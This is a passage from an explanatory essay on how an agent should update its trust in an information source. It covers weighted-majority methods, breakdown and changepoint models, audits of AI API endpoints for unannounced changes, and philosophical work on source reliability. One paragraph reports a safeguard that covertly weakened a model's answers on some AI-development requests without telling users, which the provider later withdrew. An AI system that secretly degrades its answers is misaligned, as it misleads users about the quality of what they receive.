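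Suppose the agent believes that one source, it doesn't know which, is right with probability r each day, independently. Under Bayes' rule, an error multiplies a source's odds of being that one, relative to a source that was right, by (1 − r)/r. Halving the weight therefore corresponds to r = 2/3, and cutting it to a tenth corresponds to r = 10/11. Dropping the source corresponds to r = 1, which means the agent is certain that one source never errs. If the last remaining source then errs, every weight is zero and the agent can't update any further, like an agent who was certain that the oracle was perfect and then saw it err.

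### Objections

The bounds describe worst cases, in which an adversary chooses the errors. On an ordinary river, either method may make far fewer mistakes than its bound allows, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method does better in practice. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that if errors are independent and reliability is steady, even the naive strategy of following the source with the best average record does well. But the gap between the bounds reflects a real difference in worst cases. An adversary can force 54 mistakes from an agent that drops and restarts, while one that halves weights can never exceed 33. With a perfect source the advantage reverses, since an adversary can force at least eight mistakes from the agent that halves weights and only four from the one that drops. Worst-case guarantees are also useful where the Beta model fails, such as when a blocked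 gauge causes a string of errors.

A second difficulty is that the theory needs several sources, and the agent in the running example has only one oracle. With N = 1, the agent can only copy the oracle and make the same m mistakes. In practice the agent nearly always has some alternative, if only its own guess. Suppose its own guesses were wrong on 30 of the 201 questions on which the oracle erred once. An agent that halves a source's weight after each error would now give the oracle about 540 million times the weight of its own guess, while an agent that drops a source at its first error would have dropped both. The agent can add other simple rules to the pool, such as "it never floods", but each addition raises N and so weakens the guarantee. *Learning from Experts* gives the extreme case, in which the agent invents a source for every possible sequence of outcomes over T days. One of these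 sources is bound to be perfect, but the guarantee is then at most log<sub>2</sub> 2<sup>T</sup> = T mistakes in T days, which is true of any agent.

The agent must also learn promptly whether each source was right, including the sources it did not follow. This is easy for forecasts of tomorrow's floods but impossible for forecasts of the next fifty years, and no choice of penalty can make up for that. According to Blum and Sharma, if the agent learns only how its chosen source did, the extra error from having N sources grows from about log N to about N.

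These methods are for making decisions, and their weights do not measure trust. A source can hold nearly all the weight and still be poor if the others are worse. An agent that wants to know how often the oracle will be right has to estimate that separately, for example with the Beta model. But the weights are still useful for choosing between dropping a source and marking it down, because that decision depends on how the source compares with the alternatives.

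The guarantee is relative to the single source that does best over the whole period, so it is weak if the best source keeps changing. A forecaster who was poor for a year and then bought a better gauge may take a long time to regain the weight lost through old errors. Later methods such as the fixed-share algorithm address this problem by regularly returning a little weight to every source.

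## What if the system has changed?

An operator may replace an oracle's software, a sensor may wear out, or a company may move its service to different computers. The fixed-reliability calculation assumes that none of these changes happens. In that calculation, one error after 200 correct answers lowered trust only from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent. If the agent allows even a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown before each question, the same error can lower its trust to about 74 per cent.

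### A two-state model

Suppose the oracle is in one of two states. In the good state it gets 1 per cent of questions wrong, and in the bad state it gets 50 per cent wrong, which is no better than flipping a coin. It starts in the good state, and before each question there is a 1 per cent chance that it switches to the bad state and stays there. The agent knows these figures but cannot see which state the oracle is in.

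The calculation is easiest in odds. Let o be the odds that the oracle is in the bad state when the agent asks a question. A good oracle answers correctly with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.5, so a correct answer multiplies o by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and an error multiplies it by 0.5/0.01, or 50.

An oracle in the good state has a 1% chance of breaking down and entering the bad state before the next question. If the odds of the bad state against the good state were o after the last answer, they are now (o + 0.01)/0.99.

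During a run of correct answers, each answer lowers the odds and each possible breakdown raises them again. They settle where the two effects balance:

o = (0.505o + 0.01)/0.99, which gives o ≈ 0.0206.

Odds of 0.0206 correspond to a probability of 0.0206/1.0206, or about 2 per cent. Ten correct answers bring the agent almost exactly to this figure, and the other 190 barely change it.

Then the oracle errs. The odds rise to 0.0206 × 50 = 1.03, which is a probability of 51 per cent. The chance of a breakdown before the next question raises the odds slightly, to 1.05, and the probability is still 51 per cent. The expected accuracy of the next answer is therefore

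0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.99 ≈ 0.74.

If the next answer is wrong too, the odds of the bad state become 1.05 × 50, or about 53 to 1, which is a probability of 98 per cent.

| What the agent has seen | Chance of the bad state at the next question | Expected accuracy of the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of correct answers | 2% | 98% |
| The same run, then one error | 51% | 74% |
| One error, then one correct answer | 35% | 82% |
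| One error, then five correct answers | 5% | 96% |
| One error, then ten correct answers | 2% | 98% |
| Two errors in succession | 98% | 51% |

A single mistake is enough to justify the jump from 2 to 51 per cent. Of 10,000 such oracles, each with a long unbroken run of correct answers, about 200 are in the bad state at the next question, and about 100 of those err. About 98 of the 9,800 in the good state also err. So roughly half of the oracles that have just made a mistake are in the bad state.

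### Recent answers count for more

The order of the results made no difference when reliability was fixed, but it matters in the two-state model. An agent who sees one error followed by 200 correct answers ends with 98 per cent trust, while an agent who sees the 200 correct answers first and then the error ends with 74 per cent.

A correct answer is evidence about the oracle's state when it gave the answer, and that state may have changed since. An oracle that was certainly good 100 questions ago has only a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of having stayed good. The agent's confidence that the oracle is still good therefore comes from the few correct answers just before the present question. The older answers are still useful, because without them the agent would have little idea how often the oracle errs when it is working properly.

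### How likely is a change?

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of a breakdown. The next table varies that chance and keeps the error rates at 1 and 50 per cent.

| Chance of a breakdown before each question | Chance of the bad state after a long correct run and one error | Expected accuracy of the next answer | Chance of the bad state after a second error in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
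| 10% | 93% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 94% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 98.5% | 34% |

After a long run of correct answers, the odds that an error came from a broken oracle are roughly the chance of a breakdown divided by the chance of an ordinary slip. An agent who thinks breakdowns and slips are equally common should put the odds at about even, whether the chance of each is 1 per cent or much lower.

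A run of 200 correct answers is evidence against the figures in the example. An oracle that breaks down 1 per cent of the time, and slips 1 per cent of the time before that, has less than a 2 per cent chance of producing such a record. If both rates are 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 67 per cent, so the lower rates fit the record far better. Even at those rates, one error raises the probability of the bad state to 50 per cent and lowers the expected accuracy to 75 per cent. The agent can avoid this large drop only if it has reason to think that breakdowns are much rarer than slips.

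The fault may also be milder. Suppose a broken oracle errs on 5 per cent of questions instead of 50. Even after a long run of correct answers, there is a 25 per cent chance that it has broken, because such a mild fault is hard to notice. An error raises this to about 62 per cent, but the expected accuracy of the next answer is still 96.5 per cent. An agent can therefore think that a system has probably changed and still have good reason to trust it.

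### Finding the change point

The two-state agent knows in advance how unreliable a broken oracle is. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a more general method that doesn't require this knowledge. The source's reliability shifts at moments called change points. After each one, the new reliability is unrelated to the old one, so the agent has to estimate it from scratch.

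The agent doesn't know when the system last changed, so it assigns a probability to every possible run length, which is the number of answers since the last change. When a new answer arrives, the agent multiplies each run length's probability by the probability that run length gave to the answer. It then splits each result between the possibility that the run continues, which adds one to its length, and the possibility that the system changes, which resets the length to zero. The share that goes to a change is called the hazard rate. Finally, the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to one and uses them as weights to average the run lengths' predictions, which gives its trust in the next answer.

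A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the agent is sure that nothing changed during the oracle's 200 correct answers, the hazard rate is 1 per cent, and every new reliability comes from a uniform prior. By the rule of succession, an unchanged oracle errs on question 201 with probability 1/202, and a newly changed one with probability 1/2. The two explanations of the error therefore have weights of

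0.99 × 1/202 ≈ 0.0049 for no change, and 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.0050 for a change.

The oracle is almost equally likely to have changed just before the error as not to have changed at all. If it did not change, its next answer has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If it did, its whole relevant record is one wrong answer, and the rule of succession gives the next answer a 1/3 chance of being correct. The average is about 66 per cent. This is lower than the two-state model's 74 per cent because the changed oracle may now be less accurate than a coin toss.

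Adams and MacKay tried the full method on 4,050 magnetic readings taken during the drilling of a well, in which abrupt shifts mark changes in the rock layer. They set the expected run to 250 readings, and the most probable run length dropped to zero close to the visible shifts. Predictions also became less certain just after each shift, as they should when there is little relevant data.

### Letting a source regain weight

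An agent that combines several sources by weighted majority faces the same problem. Suppose each error halves a forecaster's weight, and forecaster A is wrong on 20 days in a row while forecaster B is right. A's weight is then about a millionth of B's. If A becomes reliable and B starts to err, B must be wrong 21 times before A can outvote it.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addresses this with the fixed-share algorithm. After the usual markdown, the agent takes a small fixed fraction of every source's weight and divides the total among the sources. If there are two forecasters and the agent takes 1 per cent from each and divides it equally, A's share never falls much below 1 per cent, however long A is wrong. When the two swap roles, A overtakes B after B makes seven errors instead of 21.

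An agent that redistributes a fixed fraction of its trust among all its sources each day always gives some weight to sources that have done badly. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes the two extremes. If the fraction is zero, the method is ordinary Bayesian averaging, and if it is one, the sources keep the same weights forever and the agent learns nothing. Between these extremes, the method's loss can be compared with that of the best sequence of sources, not just the best single source. With N sources, T days and k changes of best source, its extra loss over that sequence grows roughly as k log N + k log(T/k). The first term comes from having to find the new best source after each change, and the second from not knowing when the changes will come.

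*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* also shows that fixed share is equivalent to Bayesian updating about a hidden state that can change between observations. The two-state model has a hidden state of this kind too, but its bad state is permanent. If the agent adds a 1 per cent chance of repair before each question, the probability of the bad state at the next question can never exceed 99 per cent, so the oracle can regain the agent's trust after any run of errors.

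### False alarms and slow detection

An agent may want to raise an alarm and have someone inspect the oracle. A more sensitive alarm catches a broken oracle sooner but goes off more often when nothing is wrong. The table compares three simple rules for raising the alarm when an oracle normally errs on 1 per cent of questions.

| The agent raises an alarm after | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait if errors rise to 50% | Average wait if errors rise to 5% |
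|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 100 questions | 2 questions | 20 questions |
| Two errors in succession | 10,100 questions | 6 questions | 420 questions |
| Three errors in succession | About 1 million questions | 14 questions | 8,420 questions |

Waiting for a second successive error works very well for detecting a serious breakdown, because it makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer and takes only four extra questions. It works poorly for a mild fault, since the agent would ask hundreds of questions before noticing. Counting errors over a longer period works better for mild faults, but it still takes many answers to tell a 5 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent one.

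More data can reduce both false alarms and missed changes, though never to zero. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved a limit for a simple case, in which a language model at first outputs either of two words with equal probability and, after a change, always outputs the same one. If a tester takes n samples before the possible change and n after, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing the change is at least 1/2<sup>n+1</sup>. This minimum is one in 16 when n is three and about one in 2,000 when n is ten.

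### How AI services change

AI systems offered over the internet are a good test of these models, because their operators can alter them at any time and users usually see only a name. In an early and much-cited paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the language models behind ChatGPT. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4 had usually followed an instruction to reason step by step in March, but by June it mostly ignored the instruction and gave only an answer.

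The two-state model fits this case badly because it allows only for deterioration, and one of the two services improved. It also assumes that a working oracle seldom errs. In March GPT-4 was already wrong on 16 per cent of these questions, so an error was only about three times as likely after the change as before it. If an agent had put the chance that GPT-4 had changed at 2 per cent, one error would have raised it to about 6 per cent. A single error is much stronger evidence of a change when the source rarely makes any.

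The June figure of 51.1 per cent also combines very different results for prime and composite numbers. GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so it was right about almost all the composite numbers but only about 2 per cent of the primes. Like the device that answered "no flood" all through a dry summer, it would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who asked only about composite numbers. It is therefore worth checking whether a failed question was of a new kind before concluding that the system has broken.

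Faults in the hardware and software that run a model for its users can also make its answers worse, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. When it began on 5 August, it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests across its servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

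The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Some users had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing. For an individual user, this resembles the two-state model, in which bad answers come in clusters. It also means that one user's good experience is weak evidence about another's. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its tests also failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

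In spring 2026 something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, which did not affect developers using the models directly through the API. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. In one later test, the instruction lowered scores by 3 per cent. A user who knew only that the underlying model was the same would have wrongly concluded that the tool was as reliable as before.

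Routing to a different model can also be deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests, and Anthropic said it would tell users each time. The switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but that average is a poor guide for a biologist, who might have most requests sent to the weaker model.

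Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that another safeguard weakened the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers protested, and the day after the release Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

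### Detecting unannounced changes

Users can look for changes without waiting for errors. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. Even a tiny alteration to the model tends to shift this split, so repeating these prompts is an inexpensive and sensitive test. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

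Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is a rate of about 0.7 per cent per endpoint per day. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since the researchers counted only changes with at least four stable days on either side. But they chose mostly cheap endpoints, and a change need not make answers worse. An agent that asks one question a day could still reasonably use a figure near the two-state model's 1 per cent. One that asks 200 a day should use about 0.003 per cent per question. If that agent's oracle is normally wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it has broken down would still be well below 1 per cent after one error.

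Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) faced the trade-off between speed and sensitivity in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their system sends an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals, compares the answers with an earlier set, and adds up the evidence over time. In trials, it detected a switch to another model, or to a compressed version of the same model, at the next check, but a small change to the setting that controls how random the answers are took 18 checks to trigger an alarm.

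These tests detect differences in wording, which may have no effect on accuracy, and they don't always agree. *AgentProv* (2026) compared three methods on the same endpoints. All three judged a provider's version of the model Mistral-Nemo to be different from the original, but on two other models only one method reported a difference. According to *KBF* (2026), some auditing methods also give no limit on how often they flag an honest provider. An agent cannot work out how much a flag should lower its trust without knowing how often such flags are false.

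### What difference would notice make?

Suppose the oracle's operator promises to announce every change that could affect its answers, and the agent believes the promise. If nothing has been announced, the agent can rule out a breakdown and go back to treating reliability as fixed. One error after 200 correct answers then leaves its trust at about 99 per cent. If the operator announces only nine breakdowns in ten, the lack of an announcement lowers the chance of a breakdown on each question from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. One error then leaves trust at 94 per cent, still well above the 74 per cent it would be if the operator announced nothing.

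Announcing a change has the opposite effect and lowers trust before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the operator installs new software, and the agent thinks one update in five leaves an oracle in the bad state. The agent's trust in the next answer immediately falls from 98 to 89 per cent. If that answer is wrong, the probability of the bad state rises from 20 to 93 per cent, and trust falls to 54 per cent.

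When a change happened matters as much as whether it happened. If the agent learns that the only update took place ten questions before the error, and that the oracle answered all ten correctly, the same calculation gives a probability of just over 1 per cent that the update broke it. Even late notice can therefore be useful. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to the full explanation of the serving faults on 17 September, six weeks after the first one began. Users had already received the bad answers by then, but they could use the dates to work out which ones to check again. Anthropic also reported that the faults had been fixed, although how much evidence a repaired system needs to regain trust is a separate question.

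Notifying users about individual answers is even more useful. A Fable 5 user who knows which answers came from Opus 4.8 can keep a separate track record for each model, so an error by one need not lower their trust in the other. When the safeguard is hidden, the user has to put weakened answers and the full model's answers in the same record, which makes the full model look less reliable than it is and the weakened answers more reliable.

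Too many notices of change can be almost as unhelpful as none. OpenAI has attached a code to some of its models' answers to identify the configuration that produced them, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports on 69,600 of these codes, collected over two months by sending the same prompt with the same settings. Even the steadiest of the six model names tested, a dated version that was supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes, the most common of which accounted for only 18.8 per cent of its answers. An agent that started a new track record at every new code would never have one long enough to use.

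They suggest that providers could run models on hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration behind it. This would make changes much harder to hide, but it would not show whether a software update was harmless or damaging. To find that out, the agent would still have to check the oracle's answers.

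## When an oracle contradicts what you believe, which should give way?

The calculations so far assumed that the agent finds out whether each answer was correct, but often it can't. In the earlier example, the oracle says that the quay flooded last Friday, but the agent remembers it as dry and has only that memory to check the answer against. Usually the agent should become less confident in both its memory and the oracle, by amounts that depend on how confident it was in each beforehand.

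### Updating the belief and the trust together

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the oracle being reliable (right 99 per cent of the time) and 0.05 to its being useless (right 50 per cent of the time). The 5 per cent covers the possibility that the oracle has broken since it gave its 200 correct answers, or that it is poor at questions about the past, because its record consists of forecasts. The agent's trust in the next answer is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.97.

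The agent gives a probability, or credence, of 0.9 to the statement that the quay stayed dry. The oracle denies this. Four things could have happened, and Bayes' rule gives each a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times the chance that it would produce a denial. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent whose credence was 0.999, perhaps because it also has a dated photograph of the dry quay.

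| What may have happened | Share if credence was 0.9 | Share if credence was 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| The quay was dry and a reliable oracle slipped | 6.7% | 26.8% |
| The quay was dry and the oracle is useless | 17.6% | 70.5% |
| The quay flooded and a reliable oracle was right | 73.7% | 2.7% |
| The quay flooded and a useless oracle was right by luck | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Adding the first two rows gives the agent's new credence that the quay was dry, and adding the first and third gives its new credence that the oracle is reliable. An agent whose credence in a dry quay started at 0.9 drops to 0.24 and still has 0.80 credence that the oracle is reliable. An agent that started at 0.999 drops only to 0.97, but its credence that the oracle is reliable falls to 0.29. A check that proved the oracle wrong would have lowered that credence to 0.28, so contradicting a belief this firm reduces trust in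 the oracle almost as much as a proven error does.

| Credence before the denial | Credence after | Chance that the oracle is reliable | Trust in its next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 71% |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 64% |

When an oracle contradicts a belief, the belief remains more likely true than false only if the agent was more confident in it than in the oracle's accuracy. An agent with no opinion about a statement learns nothing about the oracle when it denies the statement, because a reliable oracle and a useless one were equally likely to do so.

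An agent can easily count the disagreement twice. It might first lower its trust in the oracle to 89 per cent because of the disagreement, and then use that lower figure to weigh the same answer. It would end with a credence of 0.52 instead of 0.24. To avoid this, the agent has to calculate both revisions from the credences it held before the answer.

### Two models of an uncertain source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model of this kind in 2003. In it, a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one answers at random, asserting the claim with probability a whether or not it is true. Let h be the agent's credence in the claim and ρ the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source asserts the claim only when it is true, so after the source asserts it,

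P(reliable) = hρ/[hρ + a(1 − ρ)] and P(claim) = h[ρ + a(1 − ρ)]/[hρ + a(1 − ρ)].

The source loses credibility whenever h is smaller than a, meaning that an unreliable source would be more likely to assert the claim than a reliable one. In one of their examples, which Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) quote in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, h is 0.3 and a is 0.9, and the source's reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The formula also shows that credence in the claim rises from 0.3 to about 0.48. A surprising report can therefore make the claim more credible while reducing trust in the source.

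Erik Olsson's model allows any reliability from 0 to 1. At 0 the source is always wrong, so its assertions are evidence for the opposite. If the agent's beliefs about reliability follow a Beta distribution, a disputed answer counts partly as a success and partly as an error, in proportion to the probability that it was right. With a uniform prior and 200 correct answers, the oracle's denial of a claim lowers the agent's credence in that claim from 0.999 to 0.83, but lowers trust in the oracle only from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. Credence in the claim falls much more than in the worked example, and trust in the oracle much less, because this calculation ignores the possibility that the oracle has recently broken.

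Simulations suggest that neither model is good at discovering how reliable an unfamiliar source is. In one set, agents started with a credence of 0.5 and trust of about two-thirds, then received ten reports from one source about one claim. Agents using either model were hardly more accurate than an agent that never changed its trust. None of them could recognise a source that was consistently wrong. An agent with no opinion of its own leans towards the first report, then treats each later report that repeats it as confirmation.

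Telling agents that used Olsson's model how often claims of that kind are true helped them when their sources were usually wrong. It made them less accurate when the sources were very reliable and such claims were very often or very rarely true, because the agents relied so heavily on what they expected that they almost ignored the reports.

The simulated agents also used a shortcut. After each report, they treated the claim and the source's reliability as unrelated, although the report had linked them. In the flood example, the link is that the oracle is probably useless if the quay was dry. Suppose the agent that started at 0.9 asks again in different words, and the oracle, whose errors are independent, again says that the quay flooded. After the second report, the exact credence that the quay was dry is 0.11, but the shortcut gives 0.04. Exact updating requires the agent to remember every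 report and recalculate from the start, which is rarely practical for a person.

### A stated account and a rival account

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, describe a more general kind of doubt. A source comes with a stated account of how its signals arise, such as "right 99 per cent of the time". The agent gives this account a weight τ and gives the remaining 1 − τ to a rival account of its own. If the stated account gives the observed signal an overall probability σ and the rival gives it ρ, the new weight on the stated account is

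τσ/[τσ + (1 − τ)ρ].

The agent then works out what it should believe under each account and averages the results using the new weights. The worked example is a special case in which, under the rival account, the oracle answers by coin toss. A denial lowers the agent's credence from 0.9 to 0.08 under the stated account and leaves it at 0.9 under the rival. The new weights are 0.80 and 0.20, so the agent's credence becomes 0.24.

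The rarity of a signal therefore matters. Suppose two flood sirens are each ten times as likely to sound when the river is flooding as when it isn't. Siren A sounds in 90 per cent of floods and siren B in 0.9 per cent, and the chance of a flood tonight is 10 per cent. An agent that fully trusts these figures puts the chance of a flood at 53 per cent after hearing either siren. Another agent allows a 1 per cent chance that a short circuit is making the siren sound constantly. It puts the chance of a flood at 50 per cent after siren A but only 16 per cent after siren B, because siren B sounds so rarely that a short circuit is the more likely explanation.

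Noor and Yang prove that an agent that lets rarity matter in this way but satisfies their other conditions for rational updating must behave as if it were mixing the stated account with one fixed rival account. They also mention an experiment by Saeed in which people changed their beliefs less, on average, in response to rarer but equally informative signals.

Partial trust can also produce a form of confirmation bias. Suppose the oracle is right 99 per cent of the time, but agents give that account a weight of only 0.95. Each starts with a credence of 0.9 in a belief, and nine in ten of these beliefs are true. After one answer from the oracle, their average credence rises to about 0.915, whereas with full trust it would have stayed at 0.9. It rises because the agents partly blame the oracle for unwelcome answers, and so lower their credence less than they would with full trust. According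 to Noor and Yang, strong beliefs drift in this way when the stated account is correct and more accurate than the rival.

### Improbable answers that cost nothing

An improbable answer doesn't always count against its source. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew considers a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who tells the truth with probability 0.75. The witness says that ticket 1 won, which had a probability of only 0.01. But a truthful witness had a 1 in 100 chance of naming ticket 1, and so did an untruthful one with no favourite number. The witness's credibility therefore stays at 0.75, and the probability that ticket 1 won rises to 0.75 as well.

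A second witness, equally credible and unaware of the first, then says that ticket 2 won. The probability that the second witness told the truth falls from 0.75 to 0.43, because ticket 1 is now the favourite and a truthful witness would probably have named it. Even so, the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 1 in 396 to 0.43, the same as for ticket 1.

McGrew concludes that an answer should lower a source's credibility when it is improbable "by type", meaning less likely than the alternatives, but not when it is improbable only because it is specific. Meeting a neighbour called June with a collie called Daisy is improbable only because of the details, whereas meeting her with an elephant is improbable by type. If an oracle reports that a river peaked at 3.42 metres at 4.17 in the morning, the precision is no reason to doubt it, but a reported peak of 40 metres would be.

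The lottery example also depends on the witness having no reason to prefer one false story to another. If the witness's brother holds ticket 1, a false report that ticket 1 won becomes more likely, because the witness has a motive to give it.

### What people do

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their view of a source based only on how plausible its claim sounds. Participants read short scenarios in which a reliable or unreliable person made an expected or unexpected claim. In one, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either plenty of fluids or Valium for a severe cough. Some participants rated the claim from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made it, while others rated the person's reliability before and after reading the claim.

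| What changed | First experiments | Repeat experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim made by a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim made by an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Rated reliability after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Rated reliability after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

People believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source. This fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a source can at worst be uninformative. In the first experiments, 99 participants rated claims and 131 rated sources; the repeats had 79 participants each. The last figure in the table is inconclusive because its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.64 to +0.22, which includes zero.

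A further experiment with 416 participants didn't mention reliability. The same person made two claims, and participants rated only the second, which was neutral. They rated it 0.64 points higher when the first claim was expected than when it was unexpected. Comparisons with a group that saw only the second claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether the expected claim built trust, the unexpected one damaged it, or both.

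These results show that people use plausibility to judge sources, but they can't show whether people revise by the right amount, because participants rated how convincing a claim was instead of giving a probability, and the scenarios had no correct answer. The sources were people, and users may judge a machine differently.

### When agreement is the only test

Judging a source by whether it agrees with you can keep you from correcting your mistakes. Suppose an agent holds two unrelated false beliefs, each with 0.999 confidence, and the oracle correctly denies them one after the other. The first denial lowers the agent's confidence in the first belief to 0.97 and its confidence that the oracle is reliable to 0.29. The second denial lowers its confidence in the oracle to less than 0.01, because the oracle now seems to have failed twice. The agent's confidence in the first belief then rises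 back to 0.998, almost undoing the first correction.

The problem is the agent's starting confidence. If its credences of 0.999 were calibrated, two such beliefs would both be false only once in a million cases. Joint updating makes overconfidence more harmful because overconfidence then distorts the agent's view of both the question and the source, which affects how the agent treats the source's later answers.

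Judging an oracle by what you already believe can also drive people apart. If one person is 99.9 per cent sure that the quay was dry and another is 99.9 per cent sure that it flooded, then after the oracle says it flooded, the first will give the oracle a 29 per cent chance of being reliable and the second will give it 97 per cent. Collins and colleagues think this could contribute to political polarisation, since people meet far more claims they find implausible than claims they know to be false. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that people who follow Bayes' rule can move apart after seeing the same evidence, but that their views converge on average if similar evidence keeps arriving. That is less reassuring when they disagree about the source, because someone who has stopped trusting it will learn little from its later answers.

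Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle how much to trust a source. The oracle's 200 successes were all forecasts for this quay, and the disputed answer is about the past. If the agent treats it as one more question about the quay, trust of 97 per cent is reasonable, and a denial lowers a credence of 0.9 to 0.24. If the agent treats it as the first question of a new kind, it might reasonably start with trust of 60 per cent, and its credence falls only to 0.86. The estimate depends on which past cases the agent counts as similar, which statisticians call the reference class problem.

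One view is that both choices are rational, and that the agent may choose between them on practical grounds, such as how much harm misplaced trust would do. It could also suspend judgement or average the two estimates, but an average needs weights, and evidence that favours neither comparison doesn't provide them. In practice, the agent can work out what it would do under each choice. If it would inspect the quay for flood damage either way, it doesn't need to choose between them.

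### Duhem's problem

Philosophers of science call a similar difficulty Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A theory rarely predicts anything without auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that "at least one of the hypotheses constituting this group is unacceptable" (Duhem, quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*), but logic doesn't show which one. In the agent's case, the theory is that the quay stayed dry, and the auxiliary hypothesis is that the oracle works.

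Either choice can turn out well. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, which led them to Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses this case to show that a hypothesis added to rescue a theory can lead to a discovery, although adding such hypotheses can also protect a bad theory indefinitely.

Bayes' rule offers a way to divide the blame. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard version begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. His alternative isolates the effect of learning only that the theory h and the auxiliary a are not both true. If the two are independent,

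P(h | not both) = P(h) × [1 − P(a)]/[1 − P(h)P(a)].

If a belief h has probability 0.9, the hypothesis a that the oracle works has probability 0.95, and a working oracle never errs, then a contradiction from the oracle lowers the probability of h to 0.31 and that of a to 0.66. The hypothesis that was less probable beforehand loses more probability.

But evidence can do more than refute the pair. A useless oracle would have denied the belief only half the time, so the denial makes it more likely that the oracle was working and told the truth. Including this changes the figures to 0.19 and 0.79. In Strevens's own example, a brilliant but controversial scientist called Newstein asserts a theory and also predicts an observation. If the prediction comes true, that is a reason to trust Newstein, and so to believe the theory, even if the observation refutes the theory combined with an auxiliary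 hypothesis.

Mayo objects in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the Bayesian approach doesn't solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame, though scientists often do. The objection has some force here, because the figures 0.24 and 0.97 come largely from the agent's starting credences. Dethier (2019) argues in *How to do Things With Theory* that auxiliary hypotheses are tools that scientists should assess for reliability, rather than premises that must be true. This view suits an oracle well, because the agent can test the oracle on other questions without first settling what happened on Friday.

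### The dogmatism paradox

An agent might try to avoid the calculation with an argument that the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented as a paradox. The agent knows that the quay was dry, and any evidence against a truth is misleading. So the agent knows that the oracle's denial is misleading and seems entitled to ignore it. The same reasoning would let anyone who knows something ignore all future evidence against it.

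The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before asking, the agent may know that any denial would be misleading. But after receiving one, the agent may no longer know that the quay was dry, in which case the argument's first premise no longer holds.

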